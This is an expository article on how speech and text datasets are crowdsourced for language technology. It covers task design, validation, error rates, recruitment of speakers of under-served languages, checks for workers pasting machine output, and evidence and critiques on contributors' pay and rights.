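# Crowdsourced Platform Work in Language Data Collection and the Reciprocity Critique

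## What is crowdsourced platform work with language?

In crowdsourced platform work with language, large numbers of people produce speech and text data, each doing a small part through a website or app called a crowdsourcing platform. The platform splits a large job into microtasks, such as reading a sentence aloud, transcribing a short clip or translating a line of text, and offers them to people who usually don't know the client. The client, called the requester, is typically a company or a research group. Anyone who supplies or checks the data is a contributor, and contributors who do it for money are workers. Developers use the data to build speech recognition, machine translation, chatbots and voice assistants.

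### One sentence, from prompt to training data

Suppose a health charity wants a telephone line that understands callers in a local language that existing software handles badly. The charity needs automatic speech recognition (ASR), which is software that turns speech into text. Building it requires recordings paired with the exact words spoken. As the requester, the charity writes a prompt, a sentence for someone to read aloud. In English, the prompt would be "The nurse will open the clinic at nine."

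*Mining Crowdsourcing Problems from Discussion Forums of Workers* (Nouri, Wachsmuth and Engels, 2020) divides what happens next into design, operation and evaluation. During design, the requester writes instructions, sets the reward and deadline, and prepares the screen people will work on. It may also restrict the task to native speakers or to people with a certain reputation score. The clinic sentence is then posted as one of perhaps thousands of instances, each with the same instructions but a different prompt. During operation, a contributor who meets the conditions opens the task, records the sentence on a phone and submits the clip.

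Someone then has to check the recording. CLEAR Global, the organisation behind the Translators without Borders volunteer network, runs a collection platform called TWB Voice, where a second contributor does this. Under CLEAR Global's *5.2 Guidelines for validation*, the listener approves a clip if the voice is clear and the words match the prompt, and rejects it if words are missing, the background is loud or several people are talking. The listener would therefore reject a clip of someone reading "The nurse opens the clinic at nine". The meaning has hardly changed, but the software would learn to attach the wrong words to the sounds. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* describes how a pilot with volunteer linguists from northeast Nigeria tried to keep the ratings reliable. Contributors could rate other people's clips only after recording at least an hour themselves with an approval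 rate of at least 80%, and the ratings of appointed language leads counted for more.

On a paid marketplace, the requester's verdict also determines whether the worker is paid. Nouri and colleagues explain that workers receive the reward only if their work is accepted, and that a requester who is unhappy for any reason can block them from further tasks. Rejections and blocks both affect a worker's reputation on the platform, which in turn affects the tasks available to them later. Amazon Mechanical Turk, long the best-known of these marketplaces, gave requesters 30 days to approve or reject work before the system approved it automatically, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Other projects base pay on the amount of work that passes validation. The Kenyan speech project described in *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) paid speakers by the validated hour, so a clip that failed added nothing to the speaker's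 pay.

To prepare for training, the charity now downloads the approved clips, cleans them, and links each one to its sentence and to details such as the speaker's age, gender and dialect. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a kind of system in which a program measures the sound's energy at different frequencies every ten milliseconds, and a neural network turns those measurements into letters. During training, the network predicts the text, a program compares the prediction with the sentence the contributor read, and small adjustments to the network make the correct text more probable next time. With enough clips from enough voices, the network can transcribe sentences that aren't in its training data.

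Text tasks work in much the same way. For the Nigerian dataset in *NaijaS2ST* (2026), researchers took sentences from existing public collections, paid translators by the sentence, and then paid more than 250 people to record about 250 sentences each. In a labelling task, a worker might read "The clinic was shut when I arrived" and mark it as a complaint, a question or a thank-you. The labelled sentence is then used to train software that sorts messages. Translations and labels are harder to check than recorded readings because two careful people can give different answers and both be right, so requesters often give the same item to several people and compare their answers.

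### Read speech, spontaneous speech, transcription and annotation

The clinic clip is read speech, which is convenient because the text exists before the recording does. The Mozilla Foundation, which runs the volunteer project Common Voice, describes such clips as "essentially already transcribed", but acknowledges that people speak very differently when they read. CLEAR Global's *2.3 Read voice data versus spontaneous voice data* lists "um" and "uh", restarted sentences, regional expressions and interruptions among the things missing from read speech. A caller to the clinic line will produce all of these, and software trained only on read speech may handle them badly.

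Collectors gather spontaneous, or unscripted, speech in several ways. Some show a picture and ask for a description. For Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), contributors answered open questions, which staff sometimes read aloud so that people who couldn't read could take part. Many contributors digressed from the question, which is fine when the goal is spontaneous speech. *Monsoon* (2026) describes a platform that connects two paid contributors, usually strangers, by phone. The platform gives them a one-sentence scenario and reveals five sub-topics one at a time, which keeps them talking for 10 to 20 minutes.

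Spontaneous speech has no script, so somebody has to listen and type what the speaker said, including false starts. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) reports two collections of nearly equal size in a language of the Peruvian Andes. Contributors had validated 30.5 of the 34.81 hours of scripted speech, but only 5.18 of the 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech. The extra step of transcription is probably the main reason for the gap, though other things may have contributed. In *Monsoon*, annotators start from draft transcripts, and an in-house team then audits a sample of each annotator's work. If fewer than 98% of the sampled segments are correct, none of that annotator's segments enter the dataset.

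Annotation means adding information to existing language, such as who is speaking, what a message is about or which words are place names. Researchers often call transcribers annotators too. The jobs differ considerably in the skill and time they require, which matters to the argument about pay. The Kenyan project paid separately for writing or translating sentences, recording them, validating recordings, transcribing and reviewing transcripts.

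### Word error rate, and why some languages need new data

The usual measure of ASR is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the software's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = 100 × (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference

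Say a caller speaks the clinic sentence and the software writes "The new nurse will open a clinic nine." It has added "new", replaced "the" with "a" and dropped "at". The reference has eight words, so the WER is 100 × 3/8, or 37.5%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can pass 100%. If the caller says only "yes" and the software writes "yes it is", there are two errors against one word, and the WER is 200%. WER also gives every word the same weight. Writing "a" for "the" counts as one error, and so does writing "five" for "nine", though only the second mistake would send a patient to the clinic while it is closed.

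Jurafsky and Martin's rough figures for systems from about 2023–4 show that the WER varied widely with the kind of speech and the language. It was 1.4% for clean recordings of English audiobooks, 5.8% for English telephone conversations between strangers, and 11% for those between family members. It was 51.2% for Swahili and 50% for Bengali, even though both tests used read speech, which is easier to recognize. Newer systems have appeared since, so these figures are more useful for showing the gap than for judging current performance.

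Much of the gap comes from the supply of data. According to CLEAR Global's *2.2 Data imbalance & low-resource languages*, English, Mandarin, Spanish and French have thousands of hours of voice data, while most of the world's 7,000 or more languages have very little or none. Many papers call these languages "low-resource", but "under-served" is the better word because some of them have millions of speakers and lack support from technology. A developer working on English can use audiobooks and captioned video made for other purposes. Under-served languages often have no comparable stock of speech with matching text, so someone has to make it.

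An under-served language may lack even the sentences for contributors to read aloud, so data collection can run into trouble before recording starts. For the Nigerian pilot, CLEAR Global wanted prompts in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic, but its staff found only about 1,500 usable Shuwa Arabic sentences that they owned or that carried an open licence. Linguists wrote new prompts and adapted old ones, and the project let up to three people record each prompt. The project aimed to collect at least 50 hours of ASR data per language. CLEAR Global's *1.2 TWB Voice* lists about 58 hours for Hausa, 52 for Kanuri and 15 for Shuwa Arabic. The shortage of text may be only one reason for the Shuwa Arabic shortfall.

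### Who recruits the contributors

Requesters reach contributors in four main ways, and the choice does a lot to determine who knows whom.

On an open paid marketplace, a requester posts tasks and any approved worker who qualifies can take them. Mechanical Turk worked this way from late 2005 until Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), a former worker who relied on the site as a full-time job, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had once signed up and that tasks ranged from surveys and data collection to content moderation. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, workers were independent contractors and the site was only a venue, not responsible for settling disputes between workers and requesters.

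A requester can instead hire contractors, often called vendors, to find and manage a crowd. *VAANI* (2026) describes this arrangement in a large Indian speech project. The project team wrote the specifications, and the vendors recruited speakers, checked a sample recording before admitting each one, confirmed locations by postcode and GPS, and passed on the validated files. Meta's project also used vendors and planned for ten speakers and ten hours in each of roughly 350 to 400 languages. The vendor handles most dealings with speakers in such projects, and the requester may see little more than files.

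Speakers in the Indian project could contribute no more than 15 minutes of effective speech. *Monsoon* has a similar rule that limits each speaker to less than 0.2% of the recorded speech in a language, which requires more than 500 speakers. Such caps are technically sound because software trained on few voices does poorly with new ones, but they also prevent any speaker from earning from the project for long.

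Volunteer campaigns ask people to donate recordings of their voices for the sake of the language. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes a campaign on Mozilla's platform whose organisers recruited through a Facebook page, made tutorial videos in Pashto and emphasised accessibility over data collection. Volunteering can overlap with paid work. CLEAR Global's *6.6 Recognition* describes a scheme in which contributors earn points that bring certificates and, past certain thresholds, money.

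Finally, some communities run projects themselves or together with outsiders. The Puno Quechua team began by partnering with a local university and a community group, Illariy Ch'aska, and assessing the community's needs. Community members later led the checking of recordings. The team used a localised version of the same Mozilla platform as the Pashto campaign, so the platform alone is little evidence of the relationship behind a dataset. The Puno project was distinctive because local people were involved before recording began.

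### Pay, relationship and control

Criticism of this work often runs together three questions that can have different answers in the same project.

One question is whether the pay is fair. The reward shown on the task screen is not enough to judge this, because workers also spend time looking for tasks and doing work that requesters reject. The effective hourly wage counts all of that time. For example, a worker who earns $3 for 20 minutes of accepted work appears to make $9 an hour, but if they also spent ten minutes searching and ten on a rejected task, their effective wage is $4.50 an hour.

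Critics use "reciprocity" to mean a lasting relationship in which both sides have obligations and both benefit. Such a relationship is separate from pay. A requester could pay a stranger well for 15 minutes of speech and never contact them again. The volunteers in Puno received certificates and vouchers instead of a wage, but they worked with people who had first asked about their needs.

Platform work also raises the question of who owns the recordings and decides what happens to them. The Amazon Mechanical Turk agreement gave all rights in the work to the requester "immediately upon your performance" of the task. It also cancelled payment for rejected tasks, and the clause on rejection did not return the work, so on a plain reading a worker could lose both the fee and the recording. Even when a project has close ties with a community, the community may not control the recordings. The Puno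 Quechua recordings carry a CC0 licence, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows, so any company can train a commercial product on them without asking or paying the speakers.

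## How have speech and text datasets been built through platforms?

### Cheap labels, then cheap sentences

When Mechanical Turk was about three years old, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether its workers could replace trained annotators. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), they chose five tasks that experts had already labelled and paid for ten independent answers to each item. Workers rated the emotions in 100 news headlines, scored the similarity of 30 word pairs, decided whether one sentence followed from another, put pairs of events in order, and chose the right meaning of "president" in a paragraph.

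Single workers were usually less reliable than single experts, but groups of workers often matched them. For the headlines, the researchers compared each person's ratings with the experts' using a correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement. A typical expert scored about 0.6, and the average of four workers matched that. Fear was the only emotion on which even ten workers together scored lower than an expert. When judging whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten workers gave the official answer 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time. In the "president" task, the majority differed from the answer key on one of 177 examples, where the key had wrongly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

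The 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or just over a tenth of a cent each. The study's summary of costs also lists 143.9 hours, which *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Callison-Burch and Dredze, 2010) later described as human effort. Snow and colleagues had measured the time from posting each task to receiving its last answer. Several people or nobody could have been working during any of those hours, so the figure can't be converted into an hourly wage. The experiment is good evidence that a crowd can label English text when the answer is a number or a choice from a short list, but it is not evidence that the pay was fair.

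Callison-Burch and Dredze describe a 2010 workshop at NAACL, a large conference on computational linguistics. The organisers gave 35 research teams $100 each to spend on Mechanical Turk and ten days to run an experiment. Several teams asked workers to produce language, not just label it. Workers transcribed difficult passages from meetings, recorded themselves narrating Wikipedia articles and translated a standard test set of 1,792 Urdu sentences for 10 cents each. One team gave workers 600 short texts and collected 790 statements that the texts supported and 203 that they didn't.

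Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) did something similar on a much larger scale in *A Large Annotated Corpus for Learning Natural Language Inference*. They showed Mechanical Turk workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The corpus has about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the one the writer had intended. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs.

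Despite that agreement, the workers' sentences often contained clues to their labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a program on those sentences alone, without the captions. It chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The program had learned workers' habits, such as using the word "nobody" in the false sentences. Checking one sentence at a time can't catch these patterns, because each sentence and its label may be correct.

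### Checking the work of strangers

A requester who will never meet the workers has to build checks into the task. Suppose a health charity wants to sort text messages from patients and asks workers to mark whether each one is a complaint.

A requester can require workers to meet a qualification before they start. In 2010, Amazon supplied two ready-made qualifications, the worker's location and the share of their past work that requesters had approved. Neither measured language skill, so a requester who needed Arabic speakers had to write an Arabic test.

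During the task, the charity can mix in messages it has already labelled and check each worker's answers on them. Someone choosing at random between two labels has a one in four chance of getting two of these messages right, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten right, so it makes sense to judge workers over many tasks.

The charity can also buy several labels for each message and take the majority. Suppose three of five workers mark "The clinic was shut when I arrived" as a complaint and two don't. The charity records a complaint. How far it should trust that procedure depends on the workers. If each is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever five, four or three of them are:

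0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942

Errors fall from 20% to about 6%, for five times the price. Voting helps much less when the workers are weak, and it does harm when most of them are wrong:

| Chance that each worker is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

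Workers don't always make mistakes independently. If the instructions don't specify whether a polite report of a closed clinic counts as a complaint, all five workers may misread them in the same way, and adding a sixth worker won't help.

The charity can then weight each worker's vote by their accuracy on the known-answer items. A worker who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right on a given message, while a worker who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If workers judge independently, their odds multiply, so seven of the less accurate workers who agree have combined odds of about 17 to 1, and the more accurate worker should outvote them. Snow and colleagues used this general kind of weighting and improved the labels on two of their tasks.

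The last step is rejecting poor answers, but Callison-Burch and Dredze point out that these may come from confusing instructions as well as from careless workers. They advise requesters to try each task themselves and then on a friend from outside the field. A requester who doesn't may end up rejecting work because people misunderstood a badly written task.

Voting is of little use for translations because a sentence can have several good ones. Requesters usually ask a second group of workers to judge or improve the first group's translations, and so pay for the same sentence at least twice.

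### Too few speakers of most languages

All these checks depend on the platform having workers who know the language. Pavlick, Post and colleagues (2014), in *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, looked for such workers by posting translation tasks in 100 languages for three and a half months. Each task paid 15 cents for translating ten words into English, usually including two with known translations. Of the 5,281 workers who took part, the researchers located 1,998 in India and 866 in the United States. Among the bilingual workers who named a native language, 253 named Tamil and 23 named Swahili, while 49 other languages had 20 or fewer speakers each.

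The study recommended only 13 languages as good candidates for research on the site, including French, Gujarati, Tagalog and Telugu. Each had at least 50 active workers in a country where people plausibly speak it, accuracy of at least 70% on the known words, and a full set of translations within two weeks. None of the 13 is indigenous to Africa. The count probably overstates the site's real coverage, because the researchers chose the 100 languages with the most Wikipedia articles, which left out Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

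When the site had speakers of a language, the work went quickly. The same researchers hired workers to translate Wikipedia pages from six Indian languages at 70 cents per ten sentences, and the Malayalam translations reached half a million words in just under a week. At the time, Amazon paid workers only in dollars, rupees or store credit, which may help explain why so many came from India and the United States.

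Eight years later, text datasets still covered languages unevenly. *Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 156 labelled text datasets covering 222 languages, excluding speech and translation. Crowd workers had labelled 63 of the datasets, which covered only 56 languages. Another 53, covering 210 languages, took their labels automatically from existing material, for example by treating the bullet points of a news article as its summary. For 68% of the languages, the survey found no dataset that people had labelled by hand. Only 40 languages had any text that people had written specifically for a dataset, as the caption workers did for English.

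Yu and colleagues also looked at Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. Of its 136,884 available workers, 70% spoke English as their first language, and the rest spoke 60 other languages. Languages with more workers on Prolific tended to have more datasets (a correlation of 0.58), but so did languages from countries that submitted more research papers (0.57). The number of datasets may therefore be limited by a shortage of workers or by a shortage of researchers who know the language and can run a project, and these correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

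### Paying people and receiving machine output

A second problem is that when few qualified workers are available, unqualified people have a reason to attempt paid tasks, and since about 2010 machine translation has made that easy. Callison-Burch and Dredze paid $1 for an Urdu translation task, which was high for the site, and found workers pasting the Urdu into an online translator against the instructions. They replaced the text with images, which stopped anyone who couldn't type the script. They also compared each submission with a hidden machine translation and rejected any that matched.

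Pavlick and colleagues also used pictures, but still removed the 500 workers whose answers overlapped most with Google Translate, each with an overlap above 70%. This left 90% of the translations. The remaining workers included 47 translating Irish from outside the regions where people speak it, mostly from India. They scored 71% on the known words, against 74% for workers in plausible places, and the researchers considered this too good to be true. Known-answer items can identify workers who guess, but not workers who use a good enough machine translator. Majority voting has the same weakness, since three people who paste from the same translator will agree.

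A pilot by Yu and colleagues suggests that the problem persisted. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the sentiment of product reviews in six languages and to translate an English sentence, chosen because most translation software got it wrong. Without a language qualification, 33% of workers pasted machine output, compared with 7% of workers who had the qualification Amazon had by then introduced for five languages. When sentiment was reduced to positive or negative, unqualified workers were right 77% of the time in English but 55.2% in the other languages, barely better than chance. When the researchers kept only workers who had produced an acceptable translation of their own, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81%.

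The pilot was small, and the figures of roughly 10% in 2014 and 33% in 2022 aren't directly comparable, because one study compared single words with Google's output and the other asked native speakers to compare whole sentences. The filter worked well, but it depended on a sentence that machines mistranslated, and such sentences become harder to find as translation software improves.

Chatbots extended the problem from translation to almost any writing task. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program trained to spot machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A requester who pays for human writing may therefore receive text that a language model could have produced directly for much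 less money.

### Volunteers record more readily than they write

Mozilla's Common Voice avoids part of this problem because its volunteers can't earn money by cheating. They add sentences, read them aloud, and approve or reject other people's recordings. According to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), the project began in 2017 with English, opened to other languages in 2018, and grew from 1,368 hours in 19 languages in its first release to 33,815 hours in 137 languages in its 22nd.

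A fund supported by Meta later sped up the expansion by helping more than 170 new language communities join, which took Common Voice to well over 300 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* reports 1,940 hours of training data in 177 languages from this fund. The average is about 11 hours per language, which is a real start for a language that had no data.

Checking also depends on volunteers, and it can fall behind. *Pashto Common Voice* reports that in release 23, volunteers had approved 56% of the Pashto clips and rejected 4.8%, while 39.2% were waiting for review. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports that by release 24 the Pashto collection had nearly 1,000 approved hours from 6,654 speakers, though some speakers gave far more than others. Speakers choose whether to describe themselves, and in release 23, 98% didn't give a gender. Nobody can tell from those records whether the clips include enough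 women's speech to train software to recognize it.

Volunteers have been harder to recruit for writing. *Text Corpora and the Challenge of Newly Written Languages* (Millour and Fort, 2020) reports that more than 50 volunteers made up to 19,000 annotations marking the parts of speech in existing text, mainly in Alsatian, a group of Germanic dialects spoken in eastern France. For a second project, the researchers invited speakers to contribute cooking recipes, which they expected to be more fun than grammar. Although they designed the new site more carefully and local newspapers and blogs publicised it, fewer than ten people entered recipes. A feature that let visitors suggest another spelling for a single word did better, collecting 367 suggestions for 148 words.

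A survey that drew 1,200 replies about Alsatian suggests a likely reason people stayed away from the recipe site. Of the people who said they spoke Alsatian well, only 33% said they also wrote it well, and 69% of all respondents had never heard of the main spelling system. Millour and Fort conclude that speakers underrate their own writing and hesitate to show it to researchers. The surveys can't prove this explanation, but it fits the success of the spelling feature, which asked for one word at a time and treated every answer as acceptable. It also helps explain why so many projects in under-served languages collect speech first.

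Other volunteer projects have offered non-monetary rewards. *Bulbul* (2026) recruited Saudi speakers for its Arabic dialect dataset through the country's national volunteering site and credited them with one hour of voluntary work for every ten minutes of recorded audio. *TutlAit v1* (2026), a Moroccan project, found Tamazight speakers through campaigns on LinkedIn and Instagram and asked each for a working email address and an institutional affiliation. This is a sensible way to reach students and professionals, but it would miss most older villagers, who may speak the language every day.

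### How recent projects found and paid their speakers

The large speech collections of 2025 and 2026 mostly relied on recruiters to find speakers, rather than on speakers signing up through a marketplace. For the corpus behind its Omnilingual ASR system, Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and compensated native speakers, often in remote regions. The vendors couldn't always find the planned ten speakers per language in time, so in some languages fewer speakers recorded more than an hour each to make up the difference. The training data came to 3,350 hours in 348 languages, close to the target of ten hours per language on average, but the amount varied widely between languages. The public release, Facebook's *omnilingual-asr-corpus*, has 50 entries for Dhofari Arabic and nearly 3,000 for Hijazi Arabic.

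*Omnilingual ASR* describes the speakers as compensated, but its account of the recordings gives no rate. It describes the quality checks in more detail. Software screened the files for noise, odd lengths and damage, linguists sampled every language, and trained technicians inspected 279 languages in depth. Some speakers couldn't type their language or weren't comfortable writing it, so other people typed the transcripts or digitised handwritten ones, and each additional person introduced errors. Meta also had a second vendor's speakers listen to small samples in 206 languages, and they found the wrong language label in 20 of them. A company that buys recordings in hundreds of languages through intermediaries may therefore need other speakers to confirm which language it has received.

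The recordings were still valuable. Meta's researchers trained one model with the new data, including the recordings from the Common Voice fund, and one without, then compared their character error rates. This measure works like word error rate but counts characters instead of words. In languages that no other dataset in the project covered, the new data cut the rate from 47% to 22.6%. In 13 languages that other datasets did cover, it fell from 39.5% to 11.5%. The test recordings came from the same collections as the new data, which favours the model trained on them, but the researchers had deliberately chosen noisy, unscripted speech because software has to handle it in use.

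*AfriVoices-KE* reports what a Kenyan project paid its speakers. The project collected about 3,000 hours of speech in five languages from roughly 4,700 people, who were invited by local mobilisers, often respected figures in their communities. Speakers earned 2,000 Kenyan shillings, about $16, per validated hour. In pilot trials, about 350 read sentences filled an hour of raw audio, but an hour of validated speech took 800 to 1,000, so the rate was not $16 for an hour's work. Validators rejected about 1.5% to 5% of scripted recordings, depending on the language, and 6% to 17% of unscripted ones, mainly for poor sound or background noise. People with noisy homes or cheap phones were therefore more likely to lose pay.

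Even with mobilisers and quotas, the project didn't reach a cross-section of Kenyans. About 64% of contributors had college or university education, and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school. Only 5.2% gave an age over 40, although nearly 40% of records had no age. The app failed on some older budget phones, and weak networks delayed uploads from rural areas. Critics often say that platforms draw on people who are urban and have good internet access. The Kenyan figures support the point about access better than the point about cities, since most contributors came from the counties where the languages are mainly spoken.

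English projects can pay much more. *SteerDuplex* (2026), which describes a system for spoken conversation, paid contributors $25 to $40 an hour. Besides recording speech, they wrote prompts, model answers and marking criteria, and they were trained beforehand. Because the work also differed, the gap in pay can't be attributed to language alone.

### Has AI reduced the demand for crowd work?

In well-supported languages, software can now do much of the simple labeling that Snow and colleagues paid people to do. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared an early version of ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, measured against trained annotators, and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so requesters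 have little reason to pay five crowd workers to label each item in this kind of task.

This shows that software can replace some crowd work, but not that total demand for it has fallen. Mechanical Turk's closure in September 2026 is consistent with a fall in demand, though requesters may instead have moved to Prolific, to vendors or, like the Kenyan team, to their own apps. The unreliable submissions described above gave them reason to leave an open marketplace even if they still needed as much data.

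Synthetic speech can extend an existing collection, but developers need recordings of real speakers before software can imitate them well, and the under-served languages that most need data have the fewest recordings. Text also requires human writers where language models perform poorly. If a model writes poor Maasai, for example, a Maasai speaker still has to write the sentences. The Kenyan project paid people 10 shillings, about 8 US cents, for each sentence they wrote or translated for others to read aloud.

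## What are contributors paid, and what say do they have?

Snow and colleagues presented labels as a bargain at just over a tenth of a cent each. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, objected that researchers were boasting about such prices without considering the people who did the work. Their short opinion article contains most of the complaints critics still make about pay and legal status, though better evidence about pay came later.

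### The labour critique of 2011

To see how common the practice had become, Fort and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, in November 2010. They checked 124 results for "Mechanical Turk" by hand and found 86 papers whose authors had used the site. The results included 35 papers from the NAACL workshop, which had given participants money to spend on the site, so the count overstates ordinary use. The search missed at least one paper whose authors mentioned the site in a talk but not in print.

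Surveys found that workers earned less than $2 an hour on average, and one found an average of $1.25. In the surveys that Fort and colleagues cite, 20% of workers used the site as their main source of income and another 50% as a second one. The 20% did more than a third of all the tasks. Many researchers had assumed instead that people accepted the low pay because they were filling spare time.

The regular workforce was also much smaller than the 500,000 registered accounts. In one survey, 1,000 workers reported doing a total of between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks a week. Fort and colleagues estimated that the whole site handled about 5.95 million tasks a week, so if everyone worked at the same pace, it had between 15,000 and 43,000 active workers. The 5.95 million estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying a tracker's count by 8.5 to allow for tasks the tracker missed.

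The site had so few active workers that an oversupply of labour couldn't easily explain the low pay. Fort and colleagues compared it to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Buyers offer a low price for every car, so owners of good ones stop selling. On their account, requesters couldn't tell careful workers from cheats, so they offered everyone low pay and the careful workers left. This is plausible, but the article has no data on which workers left.

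Workers who stayed on the site had no right to bargain collectively, nowhere to complain about a requester and no guarantee of payment for work they had done properly. At least one university's lawyers wouldn't let researchers spend grant money there, in case long-serving workers claimed to be employees and demanded health insurance.

Fort and colleagues asked researchers to consider other ways of saving money, including partly automatic labelling, games that produce data, and platforms with a guaranteed minimum payment. They wanted grant reviewers to press funders to require ethics review and fair labour practices. Otherwise, they warned, funders would come to expect Mechanical Turk prices, and projects that paid people properly would struggle to win grants.

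They named Samasource, now called Sama, as one of the fairer platforms. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Sama has since faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and the trauma of workers who viewed graphic content. But *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites a three-year randomised trial in Nairobi in which people who received training and a place in Sama's hiring pool had lower unemployment and higher monthly earnings than people who received only the training. Both accounts can be true, since a job can raise someone's income and still be badly paid or harmful.

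### From a price per task to an hourly wage

Suppose a worker records 60 sentences in an hour at 10 cents each. The requester sees a wage of $6 an hour. If the requester rejects 10% of the clips, the worker receives $5.40. If the worker also spent 20 unpaid minutes looking for the task, that $5.40 covers 80 minutes:

Effective hourly wage = (60 × $0.10 × 0.9) / (1 + 1/3) = $5.40 / 1.333 = $4.05

To make the wage really $6 an hour, the requester would have to pay about 15 cents per clip.

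*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) is the best-known measurement of how much unpaid work lowers wages. It used logs of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks of all kinds. The median wage was $1.77 an hour, and the mean was higher, at $3.13, because a minority earned far more than the rest. Workers were not paid for time spent searching for tasks, doing tasks that requesters rejected, or working on tasks they never submitted. Excluding that time would raise the median to $3.18, so unpaid work cut it by about 44%. Even $3.18 was less than half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, which the researchers attributed to a group of requesters who posted large numbers of very low-paying tasks.

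Other studies found smaller losses. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites one in which the median wage on Mechanical Turk fell by a quarter, from $3.76 to $2.83, once researchers counted unpaid work. It also cites a report that workers spent 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. At that rate, a worker keeps 60/78, or 77%, of the apparent wage, which is close to the first result. The 2017 study may have found a larger loss partly because it counted abandoned tasks.

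Hours are also hard to measure. *TurkScanner* (2019) presents a tool that predicts the hourly wage of a task no one has yet done. Building it first required deciding what counted as working time. If a worker opens ten tasks at once to reserve them and takes a break halfway through, none of the ten has an obvious start and finish.

Requesters seldom have good information about how long the work takes either. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 US requesters, of whom most were researchers and 46 used Mechanical Turk. Their tasks included collecting speech samples, though labelling was more common. Eleven requesters paid their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, for the time they thought the task would take. Another eleven picked an amount that seemed right, such as 50 cents. Of those who explained how they estimated the time, twelve made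 a rough guess, nine timed their colleagues and only three ran a pilot with workers.

A requester can underpay without meaning to by underestimating how long a task takes. At $12 an hour, a task that the requester expects to take five minutes pays $1. If it takes a worker eight minutes, the wage is $7.50 an hour, before accounting for time spent searching for tasks or for rejected work. The interviewers found interviewees largely through their own contacts, so the counts don't show how common each method is among requesters generally.

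### Pay in 2025 and 2026

Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk, so its wage figures are now historical. More recent surveys mostly cover data work in general, including image labelling and content moderation as well as language tasks.

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed more than 650 workers and found that they earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above the country's average of $1.01. But their platform income came to only $58.76 a month, compared with a monthly minimum wage of $149. Most of the difference is explained by their short hours. They spent an average of 106 minutes a day on platforms, and nearly half had another job. It matters whether they wanted more hours, because a student who chooses to stop after two hours is in a different position from someone who waits all day for tasks that never arrive.

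Data workers in the United States often have to wait for tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Many such workers work for contractors that supply large technology companies, so their position differs from that of people on an open marketplace. Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time.

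For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours would reduce the effective wage to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. A union and a campaign group ran the survey, and people with grievances may have been more willing to answer it. Even so, 25% of respondents relied on public assistance, which suggests that the work is more than a source of pocket money.

Recent language projects that report hourly pay often calculate it from the time the work is expected to take. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) describes a project that paid each student €912.60 to annotate texts. The researchers expected 488 documents to take four minutes each and 104 to take ten minutes each, which comes to about 50 hours, or €18.30 an hour. If the shorter documents had taken six minutes each, the same fee would have been worth €13.80 an hour. For *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), researchers hired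 experienced annotators through the freelance site Upwork at $5 for 40 items. They calculated this as $10 an hour, assuming that a batch took no more than half an hour.

Such figures are easier to judge against local pay. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, paid qualified doctors 20 taka for writing an answer and 5 taka for rating one. The researchers converted this to an average of 360 to 450 taka an hour, which was 4% to 30% more than the 346 taka a newly hired government doctor would earn under Bangladesh's new pay scale. Rating alone paid about 300 taka an hour, less than the government doctor's pay.

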